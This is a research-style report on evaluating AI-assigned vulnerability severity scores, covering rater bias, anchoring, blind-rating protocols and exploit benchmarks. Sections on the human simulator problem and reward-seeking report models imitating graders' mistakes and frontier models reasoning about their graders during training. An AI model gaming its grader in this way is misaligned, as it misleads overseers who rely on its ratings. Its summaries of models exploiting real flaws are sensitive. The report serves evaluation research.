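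Models also share errors on forecasting questions, where real events decide the answer instead of raters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models can't have made these errors by copying the people who wrote an answer key, but similar training data or methods could be the cause.

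*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Accurate models may give the same wrong answers because those answers are nearly right, so shared errors are poor evidence that the models imitate human raters. They are still a good reason not to treat several models as independent reviewers.

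### The curl bug that the NVD scored 9.8

Human raters can also be influenced by a report's wording. In curl, a data-transfer tool, the `--retry-delay` option sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. The program multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the number was enormous, the result was too large for the computer's storage format and wrapped around to a small number, an error called an integer overflow. A user who asked curl to wait millions of years could therefore get a retry almost immediately.

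According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the project received a report of the problem in July 2019, judged it an ordinary bug and fixed it two days later. Four years later, an anonymous person obtained the identifier CVE-2020-19909 for it. The new entry described it only as an "integer overflow vulnerability" that someone could trigger with a "crafted value as the retry delay".

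The change log in NVD's *CVE-2020-19909* records what happened next.

| Metric | 24 August 2023 | 5 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Local |
| Privileges Required | None | Low |
| Confidentiality | High | None |
| Integrity | High | None |
| Availability | High | Low |
| Score | 9.8 Critical | 3.3 Low |

The first vector describes a flaw that anyone on the internet could use to take over the affected software. The second describes a minor disruption by someone who already has an account on the machine. The NVD changed five of the eight metrics, although the bug had not changed since 2019.

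Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that the NVD seemed to have seen the words "integer overflow" and assumed the worst. He noted that the entry linked to his fix, where anyone could see that the bug was harmless. The NVD's log shows that an analyst labelled that link "Patch" during the first assessment. However, Stenberg could not know what the analyst was thinking, and the NVD's worst-case rule could have led to the same score.

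MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE list, marked the entry as disputed but refused to withdraw it. It argued that the overflow could cause a denial of service if curl retried far more often than the user intended. That is a reason to keep the entry, but not to rate its severity at 9.8.

A model that had learned NVD analysts' habits could have answered 9.8 from the original description. Until 5 September, an evaluator would have marked that answer correct, and would have marked a model wrong if it read the code and answered 3.3. The description has also changed and now includes the statement that many parties see no direct security impact, so a model tested on the current text can get the lower severity from the description itself. Evaluators who use such entries should keep the original description and label as well as the corrected ones.

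### Learning the annotator

In language processing, models can pick up the habits of the people who create their data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three collections of questions written by paid online workers. A few workers had written most of the questions, so a model could improve its results by recognising a worker's style and learning which answers usually went with it.

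Telling a model who had written each question raised its accuracy on all three collections, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Results on the smallest collections were uncertain, and the gain on one of them could have been chance. A model could also often identify the workers who had written the most questions from the text alone. On OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when the test questions came from workers who had written none of the training questions.

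Geva and colleagues tested whether the new workers had written harder questions by moving some of a worker's questions into the training data. In two of the three collections, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse before because it had not been trained on that worker's writing. In the third, MNLI, accuracy barely changed. MNLI is far larger and depends less on a few workers, which suggests that a broader mix of writers reduces the problem.

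Severity labels could have the same weakness when one organisation writes both the description and the score. CNAs often do both, and many use standard phrases, so a model could recognise a vendor's style and reproduce its usual scores. The risk has probably grown since the NVD's cutback in April 2026, because more of the available scores now come from CNAs.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied people who rated texts they had not written, which is closer to the work of an NVD analyst. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. The model predicted ratings much better when its input identified the rater. For people outside the training data, identities and demographic details brought almost no improvement. So a model can learn one person's rating habits without learning anything that helps it predict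 a new person's ratings. These ratings were matters of opinion, though, and such habits may be weaker in a task with detailed rules.

*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) separates learning the right answers from learning people's errors. It used blurred, noisy or sketched pictures that people had sorted into 16 categories, and trained four models on the people's choices and, separately, on the correct categories. Training on the correct categories gave clearly better accuracy in 22 of 36 comparisons, while training on the people's choices did so in only two.

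Hou then tested the models on a separate experiment with different observers. When an observer made a mistake, the models trained on human choices gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than the other models, so they had learned some errors that people share. The effect was small, and the models trained on correct categories were usually better at predicting people's choices overall. An equivalent experiment for severity would need a large set of flaws with verified metric values, which would be expensive to produce.

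### The human simulator problem

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report information it has but its trainers lack. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge whether the diamond is safe by watching a camera. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI might represent the theft or tampering internally while the picture still looks normal.

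The trainers teach part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using people's answers as labels. That part could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Both fit the labels equally well if the people are always right in training, but the human simulator fits better if they ever make a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake.

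Suppose developers train a model on both source code and bug reports, using scores from reviewers who read only the reports. If a report leaves out a login check that appears in the code, training rewards the model for repeating the reviewers' mistake, even if the model has found the check. With enough such cases, the model could learn to ignore the code whenever a reviewer would not have read it.

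This argument is about what training rewards, and a model may learn something different. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which a model about as capable as GPT-4 learned only from the labels of one about as capable as GPT-2. The stronger model outperformed its teacher, recovering a substantial part of the performance gap between them. This may be because the real task was easier to learn than all the mistakes in the labels.

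Whether this protects a severity model depends on the kind of error. An analyst's careless slips have no pattern, so a model will tend not to learn them, but a convention such as assuming the worst case is a simple pattern and easy to learn. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and note that the stronger models in the earlier experiments avoided some but not all of their teachers' errors. A model could therefore become more consistent than the analysts who trained it and still repeat their shared mistakes.

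Harris and colleagues tried telling the model during training how the feedback was flawed. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on politically slanted articles. An automated grader judged 82.0% of the model's answers even-handed before training, but only 49.8% afterwards. When each training example also stated its slant, and the researchers asked for unbiased answers at the end, the figure was 64.8%. The model learned the bias in its data, and describing that bias partly reduced the effect.

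In their other experiment, training rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong sums. Describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed reduced the model's approval of wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6%, but it worked in only six of nine runs. A developer of severity models could similarly record who gave each training score and what that person had read, then ask the model for the score that someone with full access to the software would give. The experiments were small and used much simpler tasks than scoring severity, so this idea is worth testing but is not an established remedy.

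A capable model may also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about their graders during training, unprompted. If the grader compares answers with NVD scores, a model could learn to predict the NVD score instead of judging how severe the flaw is.

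### Isn't CVSS a convention anyway?

One reply is that a severity model should learn how experts score. FIRST decided what the CVSS metrics mean and how much each one counts. For example, a scorer who follows CVSS has to set User Interaction to Required for stored cross-site scripting, because opening a web page counts as user interaction. That is a convention, not something a physical measurement could show. A model that learns it from examples has learned part of the job, much as an accountant has to learn accounting rules.

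This reply is right about the official rules, but it doesn't cover everything raters do. Both of the NVD's vectors for the curl bug used the same version of CVSS. Between 24 August and 5 September, the analysts corrected their account of what an attacker could do. A model that learned from the first vector would learn a factual error.

Whether a model should learn an organisation's scoring habits depends on what the model is for. The NVD's worst-case rule is reasonable for analysts who lack information, and a company that has long relied on NVD scores may want a model that scores the same way. The company should then describe the model as a predictor of NVD scores. If it wants to know how much harm a flaw could do, it should prefer a model that looks for the missing information.

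*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling errors as a structured result of human judgment and offers a way to assess whether a task is better described as having one correct answer or one for each rater. For CVSS, this may vary by metric. Whether an attacker needs an account usually has one answer, but two careful raters may disagree about whether a partial data leak is serious. Evaluators should look for imitation of raters first on the metrics that facts can settle.

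### How to tell the difference

An evaluator can test for imitation by finding or creating flaws on which the two explanations predict different scores.

| Test | If the model has learned severity | If the model has learned how raters score |
|---|---|---|
| Change a decisive fact but keep the wording | The score changes | The score stays about the same |
| Change the wording but keep the facts | The score stays about the same | The score changes |
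| Train copies on different groups' scores for the same flaws | The copies give similar scores | Each copy follows its own group |
| Use flaws disclosed after training | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls if the model remembered scores, but may hold up if it learned habits |

For the first test, the two versions should use nearly the same words. For example, one flaw might let an administrator trick an unauthenticated visitor into running harmful code, and another might let an unauthenticated visitor trick an administrator into running it. A program that counts single words cannot distinguish these descriptions, but the first attacker needs High privileges and the second needs none. If User Interaction is Required, Scope is Unchanged and the other metrics have their most severe values, the scores are 6.8 (Medium) and 8.8 (High). For a model that reads source code, the evaluator could remove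 a login check from the program and leave the bug report unchanged.

The second test could replace "heap-based buffer overflow" with a plain account of what the program does wrong, or remove a researcher's speculation about later attacks. Someone who knows the flaw should confirm that both versions contain the same facts. If a rewrite omits that attackers can reach the program over a network, a lower score would not show that the model had reacted to style.

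Comparing groups of raters requires flaws that both groups have scored. GitHub and the NVD, for example, often disagree about Attack Complexity. An evaluator could fine-tune one copy of a model on GitHub's scores and another on the NVD's, using identical flaw descriptions. If the copies then differ consistently on new flaws, the difference must come from the raters, because everything else in training was the same. The evaluator should repeat the training several times, since two copies can also differ by chance. A method that takes less compute, following Geva and colleagues, is to add the scorer's name to each training example and later change only the name to see whether the predicted score changes.

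This test would miss any scoring habit that GitHub and the NVD share. To look for shared habits, an evaluator could use flaws with independently verified metric values and count how often a model makes the same specific mistake as the raters, as Hou did with images.

Testing models on newly disclosed flaws prevents them from recalling the published answer. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE identifier to the prompt, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the vector. Removing the identifier helps, but a model may still recognise the description.

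In the small-model study, after fine-tuning on CVEs from 2022 and 2023, Phi chose the right severity level for 76.3% of a held-out sample from those years but for only 69.9% of CVEs from 2024. The share of completely correct vectors fell from 63.9% to 48.8%. Some of the drop may have come from using the earlier sample to choose the final version of the model, and some from changes in the flaws or in how the NVD scored them. Near-identical descriptions of related flaws probably also made the earlier sample easier.

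A model can still pass this last test by imitation. If the same analysts keep scoring the same way, a model that has learned their habits can predict their scores for new flaws as well as old ones. Using new flaws rules out remembered answers, but an evaluator still needs one of the other tests to rule out learned habits.

### When models write the labels

AI-written scores could make imitation harder to detect, because a model might be imitating another model. The NVD's cutback has left many flaws without an analyst's score, and Dixit and colleagues present automated scoring as a way to fill the gap. CNAs could also use a model to draft the scores they publish. It is unclear how often this already happens. JFrog found invented CVEs with AI-written text in the database, but that does not show that a model chose their scores.

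Even a modest share of AI-written labels would distort an evaluation. If a model matches human labels on 70% of flaws but wrote 20% of the reference labels itself, its measured agreement would rise to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, with no change in its ability. If a different model wrote those labels and the two models agreed on 85% of flaws, the result would be 73%. This inflation is harder to notice when the two models share more errors.

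Training on labels that come partly from a model could also amplify a bias. The fine-tuned Phi model gave 20.0% of flaws a score of 9.8, compared with 10.5% in the NVD. If Phi scored half of the flaws in a new training set and analysts scored the other half, about 15% of the labels would be 9.8. A model trained on that set would learn from a higher share of 9.8s than Phi did, and could exaggerate that share again.

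Publishers could prevent much of this confusion by recording whether a person, a model or both produced each vector, and which model. Until they do, scores from before language models were widely available are the safest source of purely human labels. But those scores are also the most likely to be in current models' training data, so an evaluator who wants new human labels will probably have to commission them.

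## How should a study collect expert ratings?

Experts should rate flaws before seeing the model's ratings. Someone who reads "Critical" at the top of a report may start from that rating and adjust it, so their agreement partly measures how persuasive the model is. Suppose an expert working alone would match the model on 60% of flaws, but after seeing the model's ratings would adopt them for 70% of the rest. Agreement would rise to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88% without any improvement in the model.

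Claude and the security firms also agreed on 88% of findings in November. Anthropic records Claude's severity rating on the report before any outside review but does not say whether the firms see that rating before choosing their own. The April account of the contractors' review does not mention blinding either.

### When raters see a model's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how model suggestions affected 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

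| Result | Worked alone | Saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score against the majority | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both models' measured performance rose by more than 0.3, although their labels stayed the same. Agreement with GPT-4 was high whether or not the screen identified the suggestions as AI-generated. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

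There was no independent record of the right answers, so some of the increase may have come from workers noticing labels they would otherwise have missed. The task also had several plausible answers. The workers were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might be harder to sway.

Seeing an AI's answer can also sway experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology practitioners, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then rated the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimate did. If a CVSS scorer gave equal weight to their own score of 5.4 and a model's 8.8, they would answer 7.1, which would change their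 rating from Medium to High, the same as the model's.

The AI reduced the experts' average error, but it also sometimes misled them. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to fix a mistake.

The 7% figure understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But nobody rated the images a second time without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. Experts relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds, and less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. A reviewer hurrying through a long queue may therefore be easier to sway than one with time to investigate.

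*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found less cause for concern. Label suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy, and student annotators still corrected many of the wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that over-reliance on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

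There is little direct evidence about security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how a model's displayed signals affect analysts' decisions. The closest recent experiment is *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), which analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants chose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, though AI had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information.

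So knowing that a rating comes from AI could make some experts less likely to agree with it. But the participants learned only who had supposedly written each patch, not how a model had rated it, so the experiment cannot show how strongly a model's severity rating would influence them.

Evaluators cannot measure how much a model influences experts by counting how often they edit its answers. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system in which experts review and correct a model's assessments of bias in clinical trials. The paper acknowledges that seeing the model's output may have affected the answers that experts left unchanged, and a count of corrections would miss any such effect.

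A simple way to reduce experts' over-reliance on the model is to have them commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this worked. It also reports that explanations from the AI sometimes increased over-reliance, though they helped when people could easily check the AI's output. A working attack lets a reviewer easily check that a flaw exists but doesn't settle how severe it is, so a model's argument for a Critical rating could sway experts even if they test the attack themselves.

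### Which findings to rate

The choice of findings can change the agreement rate more than an improvement in the model can. In Anthropic's November grid, the firms agreed with 96% of Claude's High ratings, 91% of Medium, 79% of Low and 56% of Critical. An evaluator who sampled only one severity level could report any of these figures for the same model and reviewers.

Agreement also depends on whose ratings determine the sample. Agreement is 56% on the flaws Claude called Critical, but 90% on those the firms called Critical.

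If a study samples only findings that the model rated High or Critical, it will miss the model's most dangerous mistakes. In the November grid, it would leave out all 38 flaws that Claude rated Medium or Low but the firms rated High or Critical. A random sample of all findings avoids this problem but may contain very few findings at the rarer severity levels. The evaluator can instead draw a random sample from each level and weight the results by how common each level is.

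Evaluators also need to decide in advance whether false findings count as disagreements, as they do in the 62% figure from May but not in the 69% one.

### What the experts see

Experts and models agree more often when they read the same material, partly because they then make the same mistakes. If a bug report leaves out a login requirement, for example, both may overrate the bug's severity. Giving experts the source code and a description of typical installations makes their ratings more accurate, but it can lower their agreement with a model that saw neither. An evaluator should give both sides the same material to test the model's judgment, but should give the experts everything available to test whether the model's ratings are good enough to use.

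Good evidence can also make experts agree more with each other. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people and an AI agent attacked a test network and reported what they had achieved. The researchers checked each claim against records of the attack, which left 128 distinct findings. Two experts then independently rated the findings on a written five-level scale, where Critical meant complete compromise of the target or its main function. They agreed on 115 findings (89.8%), with a kappa of 0.86.

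Pairs of participants in the CVSS survey agreed on only 41% of ratings. The experts in the study by Yu and colleagues had an easier task, because they rated only the harm that someone had demonstrated, not what else an attacker might do. Their scale would therefore underrate a flaw if the tester stopped before exploiting it fully. Still, the result shows that two people can agree on severity about 90% of the time without seeing a model's rating, so Claude's 88% agreement with the firms does not prove that the firms relied on its ratings.

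If the model also wrote the bug report, experts can roughly infer its hidden rating from a sentence such as "this could lead to complete takeover." Feng and colleagues warn that even labels negotiated between a vendor and a researcher can reflect how a report describes the harm. Someone outside the rating panel should remove severity words and speculation from the report, but keep the technical facts and the evidence from the attack.

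Telling experts about earlier checks may also affect how carefully they look. Participants in the patch experiment knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, and students in 49%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken the patches' security for granted because of those tests. The experiment included only 14 professionals, so this explanation is tentative, but it is a reason not to tell severity raters that another reviewer has already approved a finding.

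### Rules, training and pay

Written rules prevent experts from disagreeing only because they use different criteria. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to look for signs of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some specialists counted fatty deposits within one optic-disc width of the centre, while others counted them within two, so the researchers had to leave these independent grades out of their later analyses.

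A practice round on flaws outside the sample would reveal such differences in time to fix them. For CVSS, the rules should cover disputed cases, such as libraries and stored cross-site scripting, and whether raters should assume the worst when facts are missing. The model should receive the same rules. Otherwise, the evaluator may mark it wrong for not following a convention it was never given.

Rules can also raise agreement without making ratings more accurate, as the NVD's worst-case rule can. Letting experts answer "cannot be determined" would lower apparent agreement but reflect what they know more accurately.

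Pay can affect how carefully experts rate findings and whether their ratings are biased. Experts who earn a fixed amount per finding have a reason to hurry, and the quickest way to finish is to accept a rating they can already see. Hourly pay reduces that pressure. Nobody should earn a bonus for matching the model or another expert, and experts should not have a financial stake in the ratings they give, as bug bounty researchers do when rewards grow with severity. An independent organisation could choose and pay the experts, so that they do not depend on the model's developer for future work.

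Some raters will not engage seriously however much they are paid. In the patch experiment, the researchers excluded 26 of the 119 participants who allowed the use of their data, because those 26 failed most of the simple attention checks. A severity study could include similar checks, such as asking which function contains the flaw. It should not exclude people for giving unusual ratings, because that would create agreement by removing those who disagree.

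### Settling disagreements

When experts disagree, an evaluator can take a majority vote, ask a senior expert to decide, or have the experts discuss the case until they agree. Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion on 1,813 retinal photographs. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-level scale from none to proliferative (the most advanced). They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on.

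The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs (6%), making it more severe in 97 of them. The majority vote had missed 25 (12%) of the 210 cases that the specialists graded moderate or worse after discussion. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26% of these cases.

The new answer key also changed the measured accuracy of the researchers' models. The figures below give the probability that a model assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen eye with moderate or worse disease than to a randomly chosen eye without it.

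| Model | Against the vote | Against the discussed grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The original models scored lower against the discussed grades than against the vote, while the improved model's score stayed the same, so its advantage grew from 0.034 to 0.044. For mild disease, voting hid most of the benefit of sharper images. Higher resolution raised the score by less than one percentage point against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the discussed grades.

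Discussion probably helped because many disagreements came from oversights. When the researchers compared the grades reached through discussion with a vote by three other eye doctors, the most common cause of disagreement was that the doctors had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A security expert who overlooked a login check could likewise correct the mistake once a colleague pointed it out.

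However, the specialists agreed on more precise definitions during their discussions, so some of the changes reflect new conventions. The specialists also wrote the answer key that the researchers used to grade each specialist's individual work, which probably made them look more accurate. The researchers chose the improved model's settings using grades from discussions of other photographs, which may have helped the model match the specialists' conventions.

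Settling disagreements by majority vote takes little effort, but it keeps any mistake that most experts share. A senior expert can correct an uninformed majority, but the final ratings then reflect that person's habits. Discussion can uncover missed facts, although a confident participant may persuade the others without good evidence. Whichever method an evaluator chooses, they need to keep the original ratings, because ratings agreed through discussion don't show how often the experts would have agreed independently.

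An evaluator should also avoid rechecking only the cases where the model and the experts disagree, because this misses the expert errors that raise the model's score. Suppose a model matches the experts' labels on 240 of 300 flaws. The experts recheck the other 60 and find that the model was right on 20, so its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 87%. But if the model and the experts made the same mistake on 20 of the 240 matching flaws, its true accuracy is still 80%.

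### A protocol for 300 findings

Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree on the same bug report, so when a model is 50% accurate, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from its own errors. They call for assessors to assign vectors independently and give their reasons. The following protocol would collect both and also measure the effect of showing experts a model's rating.

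Suppose a model has rated 10,000 real flaws in the same proportions as Claude's ratings in November: 60% High, 22% Medium, 16% Critical and 2% Low.

1. **Draw the sample.** Choose 75 findings at random from each of the model's four levels. An ordinary random sample of 300 would contain only five or six Lows. For overall results, weight each level by its share of the 10,000.
2. **Collect blind ratings.** Train twelve experts on other flaws, then assign two of them at random to each finding. Give them the code, the evidence and a description of typical installations. Hide the model's rating and arguments, and the other expert's answers.
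3. **Record vectors and reasons.** Each expert chooses a value for all eight CVSS metrics and briefly explains each choice. An expert who answers "cannot be determined" names the missing fact and lists the values that remain possible.
4. **Lock the answers.** Store a copy that nobody can change unnoticed. Anthropic's ledger already does something similar: if a firm revises a severity rating after Anthropic has fingerprinted the finding, the public page shows both versions.
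5. **Discuss the differences.** The two experts discuss each finding on which their vectors differ, still without seeing the model's rating. They also recheck 50 randomly chosen findings on which they agreed, or all such findings if there are fewer. If they still disagree after the discussion, keep both answers as defensible.
6. **Test the model's influence.** Give each finding to a third expert. A random draw decides whether that expert sees the model's rating, so that 150 findings fall in each group.

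An expert who answers "cannot be determined" for a metric may still be able to determine the severity level. In the earlier example of stored cross-site scripting, every combination of User Interaction and Scope gave Medium, so an expert could leave both open. But if Scope is Unchanged, the other metrics have their most severe values, and an expert can't tell whether the attacker needs a basic account, the score could be 8.8 (High) or 9.8 (Critical). The evaluator should report findings whose level is undetermined separately and not automatically count them as the model's errors.

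The experts would make 900 ratings, or 75 each. At half an hour per rating, that is 450 hours of work before any discussion. The table shows what the study could measure, with approximate 95% margins of error, assuming agreement is around 60% at every level.

| Comparison | What it shows | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The two blind experts with each other | How often experts agree independently | ±7 points |
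| The model's agreement with the blind experts, minus their agreement with each other | Whether the model matches an expert as well as another expert does | ±8 points |
| The model with one blind expert per finding, at a single level | How well the model's ratings at that level hold up | ±11 points |
| The model with the discussed labels | How the model performs after experts correct oversights | ±7 points |
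| Third experts who saw the model's rating with those who did not | How much seeing the rating raises agreement | ±11 points |

An ordinary random sample would reduce the first margin to about 5.5 points, but it would provide almost no information about Low ratings. The true margins would be somewhat wider than those in the table because twelve experts cannot represent the whole profession. Several findings may also come from the same project, which would widen the margins further, and limiting the number of findings per project would help with that.

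With the vectors and reasons, the evaluator can see which metrics cause disagreement, how often a missing fact is responsible, and whether the model and an expert reached the same score for different reasons. The discussion step shows how many labels the experts change when they review them, including labels they had agreed on.

With 300 findings, the test of influence can detect only a large effect. If experts match the model's rating 60% of the time when they do not see it, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% when they do, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise to 67%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably would take about 740 findings in each group. The experts may also learn the model's habits from the ratings they see and apply them to other findings, which would make the measured effect too small. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore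 not justify showing experts the model's ratings in later studies.

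## What can severity ratings be checked against besides expert opinion?

Expert ratings are still opinions, however carefully an evaluator collects them. An evaluator can also check a severity rating by running the attack, looking for real attacks that use the flaw, or seeing what maintainers do about it. Each check covers only part of what people mean by severity.

### Does a flaw have a true severity?

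A severity rating depends partly on facts about the software, which a tester can often check by trying the attack, and partly on value judgments, which no test can settle. It can also depend on facts about deployment that can't be found in the source code, such as how many organisations expose the software to the internet and what data they keep in it.

No single number can therefore represent a flaw's true severity for everyone. CVSS produces one using weights set by convention. If the other metrics match, it gives the same base score to a flaw that leaks all of a system's data and to one that shuts the system down, although a hospital might worry more about the outage and a law firm more about the leak.

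Some comparisons still have a right answer under any sensible weights. If two flaws are equally easy to attack, and one lets the attacker do everything the other does and also read private data, that flaw is at least as severe as the other. An evaluator could write many such pairs and count how often a model gives the worse flaw a lower rating. Someone would have to confirm the facts about each flaw, but not decide how much a leak matters.

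| Part of severity | Example | What could settle it | When expert agreement is a fair substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the software | Does the attack work without an account? | Running the attack | The experts saw the evidence and are unlikely to share a mistake |
| Facts about deployment | Do most users expose the service to the internet? | Data on real installations | The experts know those installations and are not all making the same guess |
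| Value judgments | Is a leak worse than an outage? | No test | The evaluator wants to know what these experts value, not what the people affected would value |

The answers about deployment and values can change a recommendation completely. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) rated 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. One of the systems they used was SSVC, the decision tree with a question about harm to an organisation's mission and people's wellbeing. They were not rating the flaws for a particular organisation, so they calculated the result for every possible answer.

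Attackers were known to have used 13 of the 600 flaws. When the answer to the question was High, SSVC recommended Act, the most urgent response, for all 13. When the answer was Low, it recommended Act for none of them and Track, the least urgent response, for five. Experts who agreed on every technical detail of these attacks could therefore still recommend very different responses if they answered this question differently.

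### Confirming that a bug is real

For memory errors, a large class of bugs, a program can replace the expert. A detector such as AddressSanitizer monitors software as it runs and reports when the software reads or writes memory it should not touch. Carlini and colleagues used it to separate real bugs from a model's false reports. They sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

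The detector cannot confirm flaws that break no memory rules, such as the Temporal flaw, which was a failure of access control. Detectors also miss many bugs in just-in-time compilers, which translate code while a program runs. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that these bugs usually make the compiler produce wrong code, so nothing crashes. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe, even though a report is strong evidence of a bug.

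A real bug can also be minor, so an evaluator who treated every crash as a severe flaw would greatly overstate the danger. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview attacked open-source projects through about 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each on a five-tier scale. Carlini and colleagues report 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, but the model took full control of the program on only ten targets.

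### Measuring what an attacker can gain

Newer tests measure how far an attacker gets after crashing the program. Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only that the faulty code runs. The next requires evidence that the bug has been triggered, such as a crash. The top three require the attacker to control memory inside the program's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain damage), then reach memory outside it, and finally run code of their own choosing. Automatic checks verify each capability, using secret values that change on every run to prevent faked results.

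Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The models could see the patch for each flaw and had three attempts of up to 300 turns each. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to run its own code. The other eight models, all publicly available, failed on every flaw in the main test, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

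An evaluator who had tested only the public models might have concluded that all 41 flaws were fairly harmless. Even Mythos Preview's failures are poor evidence that a flaw is harmless. In a second version of the test, which added reminders during each attempt, it succeeded on 16 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 21 flaws in at least one of the two versions, so it must have succeeded on 13 in both and on eight in only one. All nine models are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, which might succeed on more.

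The checks can also miss an attack that works only some of the time, even though such an attack may be enough for a real attacker who can keep trying. A capability counts only if the attack works in all three rounds of a check, each with a different memory layout. Lee and Brumley chose this rule to reward reliable attacks, and they acknowledge that it gives too little credit to unreliable ones.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). To succeed, a model has to retrieve a secret it can reach only by running code without authorisation. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

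Without the judge, the test would have attributed harm to some flaws that did not cause it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times. In 69 of those cases, it did not succeed through the intended flaw. But the judge is an AI system that has to decide which flaw was responsible, so the measurement still depends partly on opinion.

*ExploitGym* also shows that a stronger attacker can fail where a weaker one succeeds. Mythos Preview did better overall, but it exploited only 12 kernel flaws, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. So at least ten of the kernel flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit were exploitable under the same conditions.

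The test conditions also affect what the result means. Wang and colleagues found that switching on standard defences reduced the models' success rates greatly, but not to zero. A test without defences measures what the flaw itself allows, while one with defences is closer to what would happen on a well-configured computer, which depends partly on deployment. Evaluators should choose the conditions before running the test, because a model's rating could look right under one set and wrong under the other.

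The harm from flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, can be measured in dollars. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026 and added up how much each model could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model they tested. All the models faced the same flaws, so even a measurement in dollars depends on the attacker's skill. For most other flaws, a simulation can't calculate the harm in dollars.

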